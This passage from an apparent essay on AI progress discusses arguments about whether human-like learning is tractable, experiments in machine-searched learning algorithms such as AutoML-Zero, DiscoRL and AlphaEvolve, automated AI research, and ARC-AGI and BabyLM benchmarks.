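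Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that looks human-like in undemanding tests. They also argue that engineers can't avoid the problem by building one ability at a time, because combining the parts would itself be intractable.

Guerzhoy objects to the second step. The examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any source that a fast program can imitate, including sources designed to be unlearnable. Human behaviour is much more structured. For instance, people who play chess mostly make legal moves. A method could learn quickly from human behaviour and still fail on the sources designed to be unlearnable, so Hirahara's theorem doesn't rule it out. The proof shows that no fast method can learn from every source that a fast program can imitate, which computer scientists already knew.

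He also observes that the same proof would apply to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that networks have learned to classify, and even to telling bright pictures from dark ones. So a class of problems can be intractable even when the cases that matter are easy.

A 2024 report on a talk by van Rooij, published on the Dutch website Neerlandistiek, says the theorem holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Guerzhoy thinks any repair of the proof needs such assumptions, because every real learning method has an inductive bias that may suit human behaviour. A successful proof would also need a precise definition of human-like behaviour.

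Someone might try to repair the proof by noting that people can follow complicated algorithms, including ciphers. Guerzhoy replies that they usually need pen and paper, and that learning may be much easier if the data include their written working. Prediction may be impossible if the data leave out a secret key, but that tells us little about human intelligence. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that learning human-like behaviour is tractable. Later articles in psychology and cognitive science have nevertheless repeated the claim that it is intractable.

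Van Rooij and colleagues respond to the apparent success of current AI by saying that the systems still go wrong in exponentially many situations, and that anyone who finds them very human-like hasn't tested them critically enough. But their formal standard only requires a system to do slightly better than chance, and language models predict the next word of human writing far better than chance, even in passages they haven't seen. This is evidence against applying their theorem to systems of the size people are building now, though it doesn't refute the theorem itself, which is about how difficulty grows with size.

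Children also learn human behaviour from limited experience, so the task is feasible for a learner that starts with the right bias. A repaired theorem about learners without that bias would still not show whether engineers could find the bias.

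## Experiments in which machines search for learning algorithms

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, proposes that computers, rather than engineers, search for the right bias, as natural selection did for animals. An AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, is a program that starts with very little and learns how to produce general AI.

Clune contrasts this with what he calls the manual approach, in which researchers invent the parts of an intelligent machine one at a time and then work out how to combine them. He lists dozens of candidate parts, such as memory, attention and ways to explore, and points out that nobody knows how many are still missing. He doubts that people will finish this work by hand, because of the history of computer vision. Programmers first tried to write vision systems by hand. Later they designed detectors for edges and textures and let a learning algorithm decide how to use them.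 From about 2012, networks that learned everything from the images did better than both. Clune expects learned components to replace hand-made ones in learning algorithms as well.

He thinks an AI-GA would have to automate three "pillars": the network's architecture, its learning algorithm, and the environments in which it learns. Research on the first two is decades old, but when he wrote there was very little on generating environments, which he considers the hardest of the three. A program that plays Go against itself always has an opponent of the right strength, but playing Go won't teach it to drive or write poetry. Scoring candidates directly on intelligence wouldn't work either. If someone tried to breed intelligence from bacteria using IQ tests, every candidate would score zero until one was about as clever as a child.

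Clune prefers a search that keeps generating new challenges. POET, a system he helped build, creates obstacle courses for simulated robots. It keeps a new course only if the course is neither too easy nor too hard for the current robots. When a robot from one course does better on another than the robot already training there, POET replaces the weaker robot with a copy of the stronger one. These replacements often improved performance on courses where training had stalled.

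Clune calls the amount of computation that natural evolution used "unfathomable". He predicts that researchers will learn what role environments played in evolution, and that this knowledge will "shave orders of magnitude off the total amount of compute required". He doesn't say how many, and he concedes that his approach may still need far more computation than anyone had in 2019. He points to evolution as proof that the approach can work, though evolution is weaker evidence if intelligence arose by luck.

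### Starting from an empty program

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) came closest to evolving a learning algorithm from nothing. Each candidate algorithm had one part to set up its memory, one to make a prediction, and one to adjust the memory after receiving the right answer. The search could build these parts from 65 operations that pupils typically learn by the end of high school, such as adding numbers or multiplying a matrix by a vector. The researchers left out calculus, so the search would have to discover how to trace an error back to its causes.

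All the programs were empty at first. In each cycle, the computer picked a few at random from a population, copied the best of them, usually made a random change to the copy, and deleted the oldest program in the population. Testing was extremely quick because the researchers had shrunk the images to between 8 and 256 numbers each. One processor core could get through 2,000 to 10,000 candidates a second, and the main experiment ran 10,000 processes for five days:

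10^4 processes × 4.3 × 10^5 seconds × (2,000 to 10,000 per second) = 9 × 10^12 to 4 × 10^13 candidates

The true number was probably lower, as not every process would have run at full speed.

Random search on this scale could settle only about 45 yes-or-no choices. Even for the trivial task of fitting a straight line to data, only one random program in ten million did as well as the standard method. Evolutionary search was five times more efficient on that task, and it solved harder tasks on which random search found no solutions. It could build on intermediate discoveries, as Baum argued natural selection must have done.

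In one experiment, the search rediscovered a two-layer neural network trained by back-propagation. The researchers had made this much easier by allowing only the operations that such a network needs and fixing the program's length in advance. In the main experiment, they allowed nearly all the operations. The best algorithm it produced could tell two kinds of CIFAR-10 photograph apart 84.1 percent of the time, compared with 82.2 percent for a two-layer network designed by people. It used several known techniques, such as adding noise to the input and combining the weights from different stages of training.

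Real and colleagues had to put a lot of ingenuity into the search itself. In a smaller version of the experiment, none of 30 runs with the basic method beat a plain neural network. After four improvements, including recognizing duplicate programs and abandoning poor ones early, about half of the runs did. The search still couldn't have found a convolutional network or many other modern methods, because its simple programming language couldn't express them.

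### A learning rule discovered by gradient

Later experiments searched more narrowly but got better results. In reinforcement learning, an update rule determines how a system's network changes after each experience. DQN, a well-known rule that people designed, trains a network to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. It moves each estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next situation. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) asked whether a machine could find alternatives to ideas as basic as these value estimates. A larger Google DeepMind project, published in *Nature* by Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), produced a family of rules called DiscoRL.

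The search works as follows:

1. A neural network called the meta-network serves as the update rule. It reads an agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and outputs targets for what the agent should do and predict. At first its weights are random, so the rule is useless.
2. A large population of agents play different games. Each agent adjusts its own network towards the targets it receives.
3. The computer measures how well the agents perform after these adjustments. It then works backwards through the adjustments to calculate how each weight in the meta-network should change to make the agents do better. This calculation gives the meta-gradient.
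4. The computer changes the meta-network accordingly and repeats the process, replacing old agents with new ones.
5. When the search ends, the researchers freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents on other games.

The agents also make predictions that have no meaning assigned in advance. The designers of DQN decided that its network should predict future reward, but here the meta-network determines what the agents learn to predict. Oh and colleagues found that some predictions anticipated large rewards, and others anticipated how undecided the agent would soon be between actions.

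The researchers trained one version, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and tested it on two collections outside its training set, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added those collections to the training set to produce Disco103, and tested both versions on three other games: Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that the discovered rules beat or were competitive with the best existing ones on several difficult benchmarks. The rules also worked for agents much larger than those used in the search, and they improved as the number and variety of training games increased.

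Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 cores of Google's TPU chips, according to Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*. At the chips' advertised peak of about 6 × 10^13 FLOP/s per core, that is:

2,048 cores × 216,000 seconds × 6 × 10^13 FLOP/s ≈ 3 × 10^22 FLOP

That is less than a seven-hundredth of the estimate for training GPT-4, and over 10^18 times less than Cotra's figure for evolution. But the search had less to find than evolution did, because people supplied the agents' networks, the method for adjusting them, the games and the rewards. The meta-network only had to supply the targets, so the difference in computation doesn't measure how much more efficient the search was than evolution.

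The experiment does counter Byrnes's objection that slow tests give a search too little information, because a meta-gradient indicates how to change every weight in the rule after one round of testing. Byrnes also doubts that a search could invent a learning algorithm nobody understood. The rule is a small counterexample, since Oh and colleagues had to study it afterwards to find out what it predicted. However, the method requires a rule that can change smoothly, and calculating the meta-gradient takes a lot of memory.

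### Testing the rule on small agents

Gaspard, an independent researcher, tested Disco103, DQN and his own rule, GREMLIN, on six games designed by people. GREMLIN had been trained on games generated by random neural networks. He used small agents and trained each for four million steps. The Atari agents read the 128 bytes of the game's memory instead of the screen. The table shows average scores over five agents, where higher is better.

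| Game | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 beat DQN on only two of the six games, and its lead on Seaquest is small compared with the differences between individual agents. This test doesn't show the rule at its best, because Oh and colleagues developed it with much larger agents that learned from images over up to 200 million steps. But a rule with an advantage in general learning should also help small agents with little training. If Disco103's advantage depends on large agents and long training, it is an improvement for that kind of training rather than a general shortcut.

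It is also unclear whether a learning rule found this way would work in settings with several learners. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) notes that the search took place in single-agent games, where the rules of the world stay the same. A teammate that is also learning keeps changing its behaviour, and a rule found in a stable world may not cope with that.

GREMLIN is a small test of Clune's idea that machines can generate their own learning environments. In each of its 16 games, a random network determines how the agent's actions change the situation. The agent earns reward partly by matching a hidden random strategy and partly by reaching situations that another random network scores highly. Gaspard kept only games in which a version of DQN could learn to beat simple strategies, such as always taking the same action. The search used 225 million steps,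 under a hundredth of the 34 billion that Disco57 needed to reach its best reported rule.

The rule the search found outperformed an untrained one on all 26 games in the study, including four generated and six human-designed games that the search had never used. On the four unseen generated games, it closed 96 percent of the average gap between random play and DQN, but it scored below DQN on every human-designed game. A machine can therefore learn something about how to learn from random environments, but one small run can't show whether the method would overtake hand-designed rules with more computation. Gaspard also designed the family of games himself, so the machine didn't create the environments entirely on its own.

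### Search guided by language models

A random change to a program usually breaks it or does nothing. Language models have learned from huge amounts of code written by people, so the changes they suggest are much more likely to run and to make sense. AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in June 2025, combines such a model with an evolutionary search:

1. The user describes the problem and provides a simple program that solves it badly. The user also writes an evaluator, which is a program that scores solutions.
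2. The system chooses some of the better programs found so far and puts them into a prompt.
3. A language model suggests changes to the code.
4. The computer runs the changed programs, and the evaluator scores them.
5. The system adds the best working programs to its database and starts again.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the language model's role to mutation and the evaluator's to natural selection. To avoid getting stuck on one idea, the system preserves variety as well as quality. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions two ways to do this. One keeps several separate populations, and the other, MAP-Elites, keeps the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one. Clune and his colleagues developed MAP-Elites and related methods before language models could write useful code.

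AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The obvious method needs 64, and one that Volker Strassen found in 1969 needs 49. Novikov and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to speed up a routine in the training of Google's Gemini models by 23 percent, which shortened training overall by about 1 percent.

A language model can greatly reduce the number of attempts a search needs. Suppose a program needs five changes, none of which helps without the others, and the model is a thousand times more likely than chance to suggest each one. The search then needs 1,000^5, or 10^15, times fewer attempts. But each attempt takes much more computation. A model with 100 billion weights uses about 2 × 10^11 FLOP for each word or word fragment it writes, so a suggestion of a thousand words takes at least 2 × 10^14 FLOP. Making 10^13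 such suggestions, roughly the number of candidates in AutoML-Zero, would take about a hundred times GPT-4's training compute, so searches that use language models this way have to succeed with far fewer candidates.

People also have to give these searches a reliable way to score each candidate. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months refining their goals, because they discovered hidden requirements only after seeing what the system produced. Scoring can also be slow. A computer can often check a mathematical solution in seconds, but checking a new way to train language models may require training one, which takes much longer.

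The method has already produced learning algorithms. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs*, a summary of research at Google DeepMind, describes how AlphaEvolve searched for ways to learn games with hidden information, such as poker. It found a new variant of regret minimization, a technique in which a player repeatedly shifts towards the actions that would have worked better. The variant changes how much weight it gives to earlier rounds when results become more volatile, and it reportedly outperformed the best existing methods. This is more novel than rediscovering back-propagation, though it still modifies an established family of algorithms.

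Other groups have built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source successor that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. It also beat two other open systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on six of nine problems under the same conditions. So the approach doesn't depend on one company's private software. It remains unclear which kind of search finds the best learning algorithms, because hardly anyone had compared them until recently (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, 2025).

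The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Clune and others introduced in 2025, uses guided search to improve the program that does the searching. It begins with a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and test software. The agent examines tasks it has failed and proposes a change to its own code. The system tests the new version on programming tasks and keeps it in an archive if it still works, even if it scores lower than the version it came from, because a poor version may lead to a better one. Any agent in the archive can be the starting point for the next version.

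The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so the newer system relies on tests, much as Legg expected for very general predictors. Its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 percent. The system improved the tools and procedures around its language model, such as how it edits files and checks its attempts, but did not change the model or how it learns.

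### AI systems as researchers

AI companies now use their models for much of their routine research work, including writing code and running experiments. According to an index Anthropic published in September 2026, its Claude models "led" 26 percent of its AI research work in August under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so they could make the same kinds of errors as the system they were judging. Leading a task also doesn't require deciding which tasks are worth doing.

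In a system card, the safety report that it publishes with a new model, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. The two findings are compatible. Suppose 26 percent of research time dropped to zero and people did everything else at the old speed. Research would then go at most

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

times as fast. To double the pace in this way, AI systems would have to take over at least half of the work and do it instantly. They could also raise the pace by improving the quality of the research, which this formula leaves out.

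Kirgis and colleagues tested research ability more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents two unpublished research questions and asked the researchers who had worked on those questions to judge the resulting papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both papers. Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents would succeed, but they suggest that agents could already carry out a research project, though not well enough for experts to accept the result.

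The most important question for dates is whether AI research can speed itself up. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in AI makes researchers productive enough to add another *r* percent, which in turn adds *r*² percent, and so on. If *r* is less than 1, the total improvement is

1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r) percent

With *r* at 0.5, the feedback doubles the original gain and then dies out. If *r* is 1 or more, the gains continue without further outside input. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet self-sustaining. The speed-up could still be substantial, because a loop with *r* at 0.8 would multiply each gain by five.

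### Improving known methods and finding new ones

All these results concern improvements to methods people already had, or new components within a framework people designed. AutoML-Zero mostly rediscovered known techniques. DiscoRL found a new update rule, but for standard neural networks that learn by standard adjustments. AlphaEvolve improves a program someone already wrote, and the Darwin Gödel Machine did not change its language model. Anthropic's index measures a share of the research Anthropic was already doing. None of these searches has produced a learner that acquires unfamiliar skills the way people do.

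Clune's work suggests why improving existing learning algorithms may be easier to automate than discovering new ones. He argues that searching directly for an ambitious goal tends to fail, because the steps that lead there often look like failures when judged by that goal. Engineers trying to build faster ovens would never have invented the microwave oven, which came from radar research. An unfamiliar learning algorithm may similarly do worse at first than a method that thousands of people have refined for years, so a search that keeps whatever scores best on current benchmarks would discard it. Preserving a variety of candidates makes this less likely, but somebody still has to choose which kinds of variety matter.

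If Amodei is right about scaling, automated improvement of known methods would bring general intelligence closer. It might do little to find the algorithm that Byrnes thinks is missing, though it could help indirectly if the same systems become good enough to search for it too.

### Whether computation limits research

Some researchers expect a shortage of computation to limit automated research. New ideas need testing, and a method that works in a small network may fail in a large one. If each serious experiment occupies thousands of chips, a million extra AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for them. Others reply that better researchers would choose more informative experiments, make code run faster, and find small tests that predict the results of large ones.

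Economists describe the disagreement with a formula for how two inputs combine. If *K* is the computation available for experiments and *L* is the amount of research labour, human or artificial, the output of research might be

(½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The value of ρ determines how well one input can replace the other. Suppose we hold *K* at 1 and increase *L* from 1 to a million. If ρ is 0.5, output rises about 250,000-fold. If ρ is −1, output less than doubles, because the shortage of computation limits it. Economists call the inputs substitutes when ρ is above 0 and complements when it is below 0.

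Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate which case applies, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, computation and labour are substitutes. Their second model accounts for the growth of the most advanced AI systems, which makes experiments at the frontier need more computation every year. In that model, the two are complements. The answer depends on whether useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the leading systems, and data from four companies aren't enough to settle that. The data also come from a period when people did almost all the research, and a large population of AI systems doing research might use computation differently.

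The search experiments contain some evidence both for and against a shortcut. In AutoML-Zero, recognizing duplicates made the search four times faster, and stopping poor candidates early made it another five times faster. Real and colleagues add that comparable searches for network architectures went from needing hundreds of graphics chips to needing one in two years. In these cases, better methods replaced a great deal of computation. But Oh and colleagues found that their learning rule kept improving as they used more computation in the search, and Gaspard's search, which used much less, produced a weaker rule. He also used smaller agents and different games, so the difference in computation may not fully explain the weaker result.

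Computation limits the search for a shortcut more if candidate algorithms have to be tested at large scale. A company with 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 FLOP/s, has 10^20 FLOP/s in total. If Byrnes is right that the algorithm he has in mind needs only about 2 × 10^22 FLOP to reach human level, the company could run a full test every 200 seconds, or more than 400 a day, at perfect efficiency. If a design could be judged only at the scale of GPT-4, each test would take about two and a half days, and the company could run about 150 a year, unless researchers found a smaller experiment that gave the same answer.

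## Experiments on learning from little data

If somebody finds a better learning algorithm, systems that run it should gain more skill from the same experience. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet made this the definition of intelligence. He calls it skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains across a range of tasks, given what it knew beforehand and how much practice it had. Without some weighting terms, his formula is

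intelligence = average over tasks of (skill reached × difficulty of generalizing) / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalizing is harder the less a task resembles what the system has practised, and prior knowledge counts only if it helps with the task. Suppose two programs play chess equally well, one after a million games and the other after a hundred. The second is far more intelligent by this measure, unless its programmers wrote good strategies into it, in which case that prior knowledge offsets its needing fewer games. Chollet defines these quantities by the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly, for the same reason that nobody can run Solomonoff induction. The formula also leaves out computation, so a system that thinks for a week before each move can score as well as one that moves at once.

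Inherited expectations also count as prior knowledge, so a fair test has to use tasks for which people and machines start with about the same useful knowledge. Chollet tried to create such a test with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI-1). Its puzzles rely only on ideas that young children have, such as that objects persist and that shapes can be symmetrical.

### Puzzles with a few examples

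In one kind of ARC puzzle, you see three pairs of coloured grids. In the first grid of each pair, a few blocks hang at different heights on a black background. In the second, the same blocks have dropped to the bottom. You then get a new grid with blocks in different places and have to draw its partner, choosing the colour of every cell. The next puzzle has a different rule, such as deleting everything except the largest shape. Puzzles usually come with two to six examples, according to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026). There are ten colours, so even a 10 × 10 answer can be filled in 10^100 ways, far too many to solve by guessing.

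Two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97 and 98 percent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. Its puzzles combine several rules and take people about five minutes each, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. The organizers say people can solve all of them, by which they mean that at least two testers solved each puzzle. A typical person might not solve every one.

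Computers did badly at first. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20 percent of the tasks by trying combinations of hand-written operations, which is roughly Levin's search with a well-chosen programming language. Language models did little better until developers trained them to reason at length before answering.

### Very small networks

In 2025, researchers at the company Sapient Intelligence introduced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). It has 27 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, while outside estimates give GPT-4 about 1.8 trillion. According to the claims that made it famous, listed in *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025), HRM beat o3-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, with only 1,000 training examples. Its designers credited its brain-inspired structure, in which one part updates slowly and another quickly.

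The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, evaluated the model on hidden puzzles and then changed one component at a time to see which mattered. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports scores of 32 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 percent on ARC-AGI-2. The two-speed structure made little difference, since an ordinary network of similar size did almost as well. Much of the performance came from an outer loop in which the model repeatedly revises its draft answer, and the loop helped mostly during training. The model also needed altered copies of the training puzzles, but although its designers had used 1,000 per puzzle, 300 were enough.

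The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung published later that year, keeps the repeated revision and simplifies the rest. It has 7 million parameters but did better than HRM on both tests. The table also includes CompressARC and a model from Cognizant. The scores come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences mean little.

| Model | Training | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
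|---|---|---|---|
| HRM, 27 million parameters | ARC puzzles and altered copies | 32% | 2% |
| TRM, 7 million parameters | ARC puzzles and altered copies | about 45% | 8% |
| CompressARC | only the puzzle it is solving | 20–34% | about 4% |
| Cognizant, 75 million parameters | ARC puzzles and altered copies | about 76% | about 17% |

HRM and TRM learn a new puzzle's rule through training, whereas a person works it out by looking at the examples. Before the test, the researchers train the network on the test puzzles' examples, without the hidden answers, and give each puzzle a label. During the test, the network receives the label and the new grid. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that accuracy falls to zero when the correct label is replaced with a blank or random one. The network stores each puzzle's rule under its label, so a new puzzle requires more training. Combining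 answers to 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle also accounted for 10.75 percentage points of TRM's score.

CompressARC learns from much less data. Isaac Liao and colleagues train a fresh network on each puzzle alone and look for the shortest description of its grids, a practical method related to Solomonoff induction. ARC Prize gave the work third place in its 2025 paper awards. But Liao and colleagues built some regularities of the puzzles into the network, such as the fact that swapping two colours throughout a puzzle usually leaves its rule unchanged. Chollet's formula counts these as prior knowledge.

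Cognizant's model has the highest score, although this is the company's own figure for public puzzles. Training the model and generating its answers took just over four hours on one H100 chip:

4 × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 FLOP/s ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP

That is about 1.5 million times less than the estimate for training GPT-4. But the network is not a shortcut to general intelligence, because it can only solve ARC puzzles. Its score drops to about 17 percent even on ARC-AGI-2, which has the same kind of grids. Its designers preserved the two-dimensional layout of the grids and altered the examples in ways that suited the puzzles. As with Zador's wiring rules, knowing the structure of a problem can replace a great deal of computation. A general shortcut would need a structure that suits most of the things people learn, and success on coloured grids is weak evidence that such a structure exists.

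### Games without instructions

In March 2026, the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the puzzles with simple computer games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned. To keep the games distinct, the designers checked for pairs that were probably too similar, meaning that one program that could play both games was no more than half as long as two separate programs.

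Scoring follows Chollet's emphasis on experience. For each level that an AI system completes, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives the score as

(actions a person needed / actions the AI needed)²

with a cap slightly above 1 and more weight for later levels. A system that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 25 percent, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1 percent. In practice, the testers stop a system after about five times the human number, so almost any completed level earns at least 4 percent. At release, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.50 percent. Its score was low mainly because it failed to finish most levels, rather than because it finished them slowly.

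Later scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes information between a model and the game. OpenAI examined how the official harness handled GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 7.8 percent. After every move, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning and kept only its moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest part of this record when it grew too long. OpenAI reports in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that keeping the reasoning and summarizing old material instead of deleting it raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

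In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it keeps. It scored 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for preserving reasoning and summarizing long records. Some coverage compared the 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different harnesses. With the Standard harness, scores rose from 0.50 percent for the best model in March to 7.8 percent for Sol and 62.7 percent for Astra.

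The Standard harness is better for comparing models because it is the same for every model. The adapter may be closer to the conditions for human players, who remember what they were thinking on the previous move. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter, well above its best score with the Standard harness. Much of what held it back with the Standard harness was therefore losing track of what it had already worked out.

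### What people scored and what it cost

To set the human baseline, the foundation tested 486 members of the public. Ten people tried each game, and a game could enter the test only if at least two of them finished it. So when the foundation says, as it usually does, that "humans can solve 100 percent", it is describing the group rather than an average player. OpenAI estimated from the logs of the public games that the average tester would have scored 48 percent. The private games are harder, so the average person might do worse on those.

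ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, at its maximum setting with the adapter, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. On average, it used 51.7 percent fewer actions per level. The baseline is the median for people who completed the level, so it excludes players who got stuck. ARC Prize had wrongly expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even after learning to finish the games.

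Astra cost far more than the human players, however. Its best run with the Standard harness cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $470 a game, and its best run with the adapter cost about $340 a game. The foundation paid people roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. Most of that was for their time, and the energy a brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent at household electricity prices. Astra learned these games from less experience than people needed, but Chollet's formula doesn't count how much more it cost.

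### Learning or preparation

A high score on new puzzles could come from general learning ability or from practice on thousands of similar ones. Keeping the test puzzles secret doesn't rule out practice. A laboratory can have a model invent puzzles in the same format, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of these practice puzzles, few of the secret ones will be very different from something the model has practised.

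The ARC-AGI-3 paper gives evidence that models had seen a lot of ARC data. The first two ARC tests use a number for each colour. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, its prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours, yet the model's reasoning correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. It must have learned the code in training. This makes good scores on those tests weaker evidence of fast learning, though it doesn't prove that the model had memorized any answers.

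ARC-AGI-3 makes this kind of preparation harder. Only 25 games are public, and the 110 private ones deliberately use mostly different mechanics. Researchers at Duke University built a harness after seeing three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of one game, but left it at 0 on another. Expert preparation could therefore help a model solve some games without making it better at games in general.

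Astra did well on private games, so memorizing the public ones can't explain its score. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings from independent researchers that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimization. That might apply to the results with OpenAI's adapter, but it poorly explains the improvement on the Standard harness, which is the same for every company. Astra also wrote itself compact notes on each game's objects and rules, as one would expect of a system learning an unfamiliar game.

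OpenAI could still have trained Astra on many similar invented games. If so, that practice taught it to learn new games of the same kind quickly, much as training on varied Atari games helped DiscoRL learn other games. That is real learning ability, but it is uncertain how widely it applies, because all the ARC-AGI-3 games are deterministic, have definite goals and fit on a small grid. The foundation calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalization and does not claim that Astra is AGI. A stronger test would use a kind of task that OpenAI had not prepared for, with goals that are harder to check.

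### The words a child hears

The data that people and models learn from can be compared more directly for language. Children hear about two million to seven million words a year, so a 13-year-old has usually heard fewer than 100 million. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, an essay from August 2025, puts the training data of leading models at tens of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Even ten trillion is 100,000 times what the child has heard.

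The ratio exaggerates the difference in learning ability. The models also learn law, chemistry and dozens of languages, which no child does. Children get information from sight, touch and conversation, and they may inherit expectations about language. A fairer test would compare how well people and machines learn the same thing from the same number of words.

BabyLM, an annual competition that began in 2023, limits the training text to 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter category. One of its tests presents pairs of sentences such as "The dogs near the gate bark" and "The dogs near the gate barks", and checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical one. In the first year, the winning models outperformed some models trained on trillions of words. Models can therefore learn much of English grammar from roughly the amount of language a child hears, without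 a radically new algorithm.

Unlike children, the winners went through the same text many times. In 2024, the organizers found that entries that used more computation generally did better, so some of the apparent data efficiency came from processing the text for longer. Adding pictures did not help. No entry in the category that combined images and text beat the organizers' baseline models, which makes it less likely that machines need so much text merely because they can't see.

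For the 2025 round, the organizers limited models to ten passes through the data. Some entries still outperformed the best methods from earlier years, and differences in computation did not fully explain which entries did best. New training objectives and network designs produced most of the strongest results. Better methods can reduce the need for data, but the entries were modified versions of standard language models, and none could learn a job or hold a conversation as a 13-year-old can.

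### Slow training and fast use

Some critics of scaling argue that a system trained this way can't be general, however many skills it has. If general intelligence is the ability to learn quickly, a system that learns thousands of skills slowly doesn't have it. More data can't always make up for slow learning, either. Hardly anyone records psychotherapy sessions or private business negotiations, so a system that needs a million examples may never get them. In fields that change quickly, a skill can be out of date before the system has learned it.

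Driving is a common example. According to *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, a teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours, while Waymo's driverless cars had logged millions of hours by 2025 and were still working up to motorways and snow. The gap is too large to dismiss, even though the teenager has years of earlier experience to draw on and Waymo aims to be much safer than a new driver.

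Defenders of language models reply that training corresponds to evolution, and that critics should look instead at the learning that happens afterwards. Training is slow, but a trained model can learn quickly from its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. Given the rules of an invented game or a few examples of an unusual format, it often uses them correctly straight away.

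The essay reasonably objects that examples in context may only have prompted models to use what they had already learned. If models really learned quickly from such examples, they should have been able to solve ARC puzzles, but in 2025 they still had trouble with many of them. Astra's results have since weakened this objection considerably, because it learned unfamiliar games from fewer actions than people needed. Some doubt remains, since familiarity with similar games may have helped.

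The critics are right about training, because the 100,000-fold difference in words remains and BabyLM's improvements have been modest. The ARC-AGI-3 results favour the defenders, at least for short tasks with clear rules. They are also evidence against Byrnes's claim that language models lack the core of intelligence, though he could answer that a small grid world does not require that core. The two sides would disagree most about a task that takes months and has little written about it, because a model would have to keep learning long after its context window was full.

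### Keeping what was learned

Continual learning means acquiring new knowledge and skills while working, without losing the old ones. People do this all the time. A language model normally stops changing when its training ends, so what it works out for one user doesn't carry over to the next. Notes and summaries can help, as they did in the ARC-AGI-3 games, but those games last a few hundred moves, which is much shorter than a year in a job.

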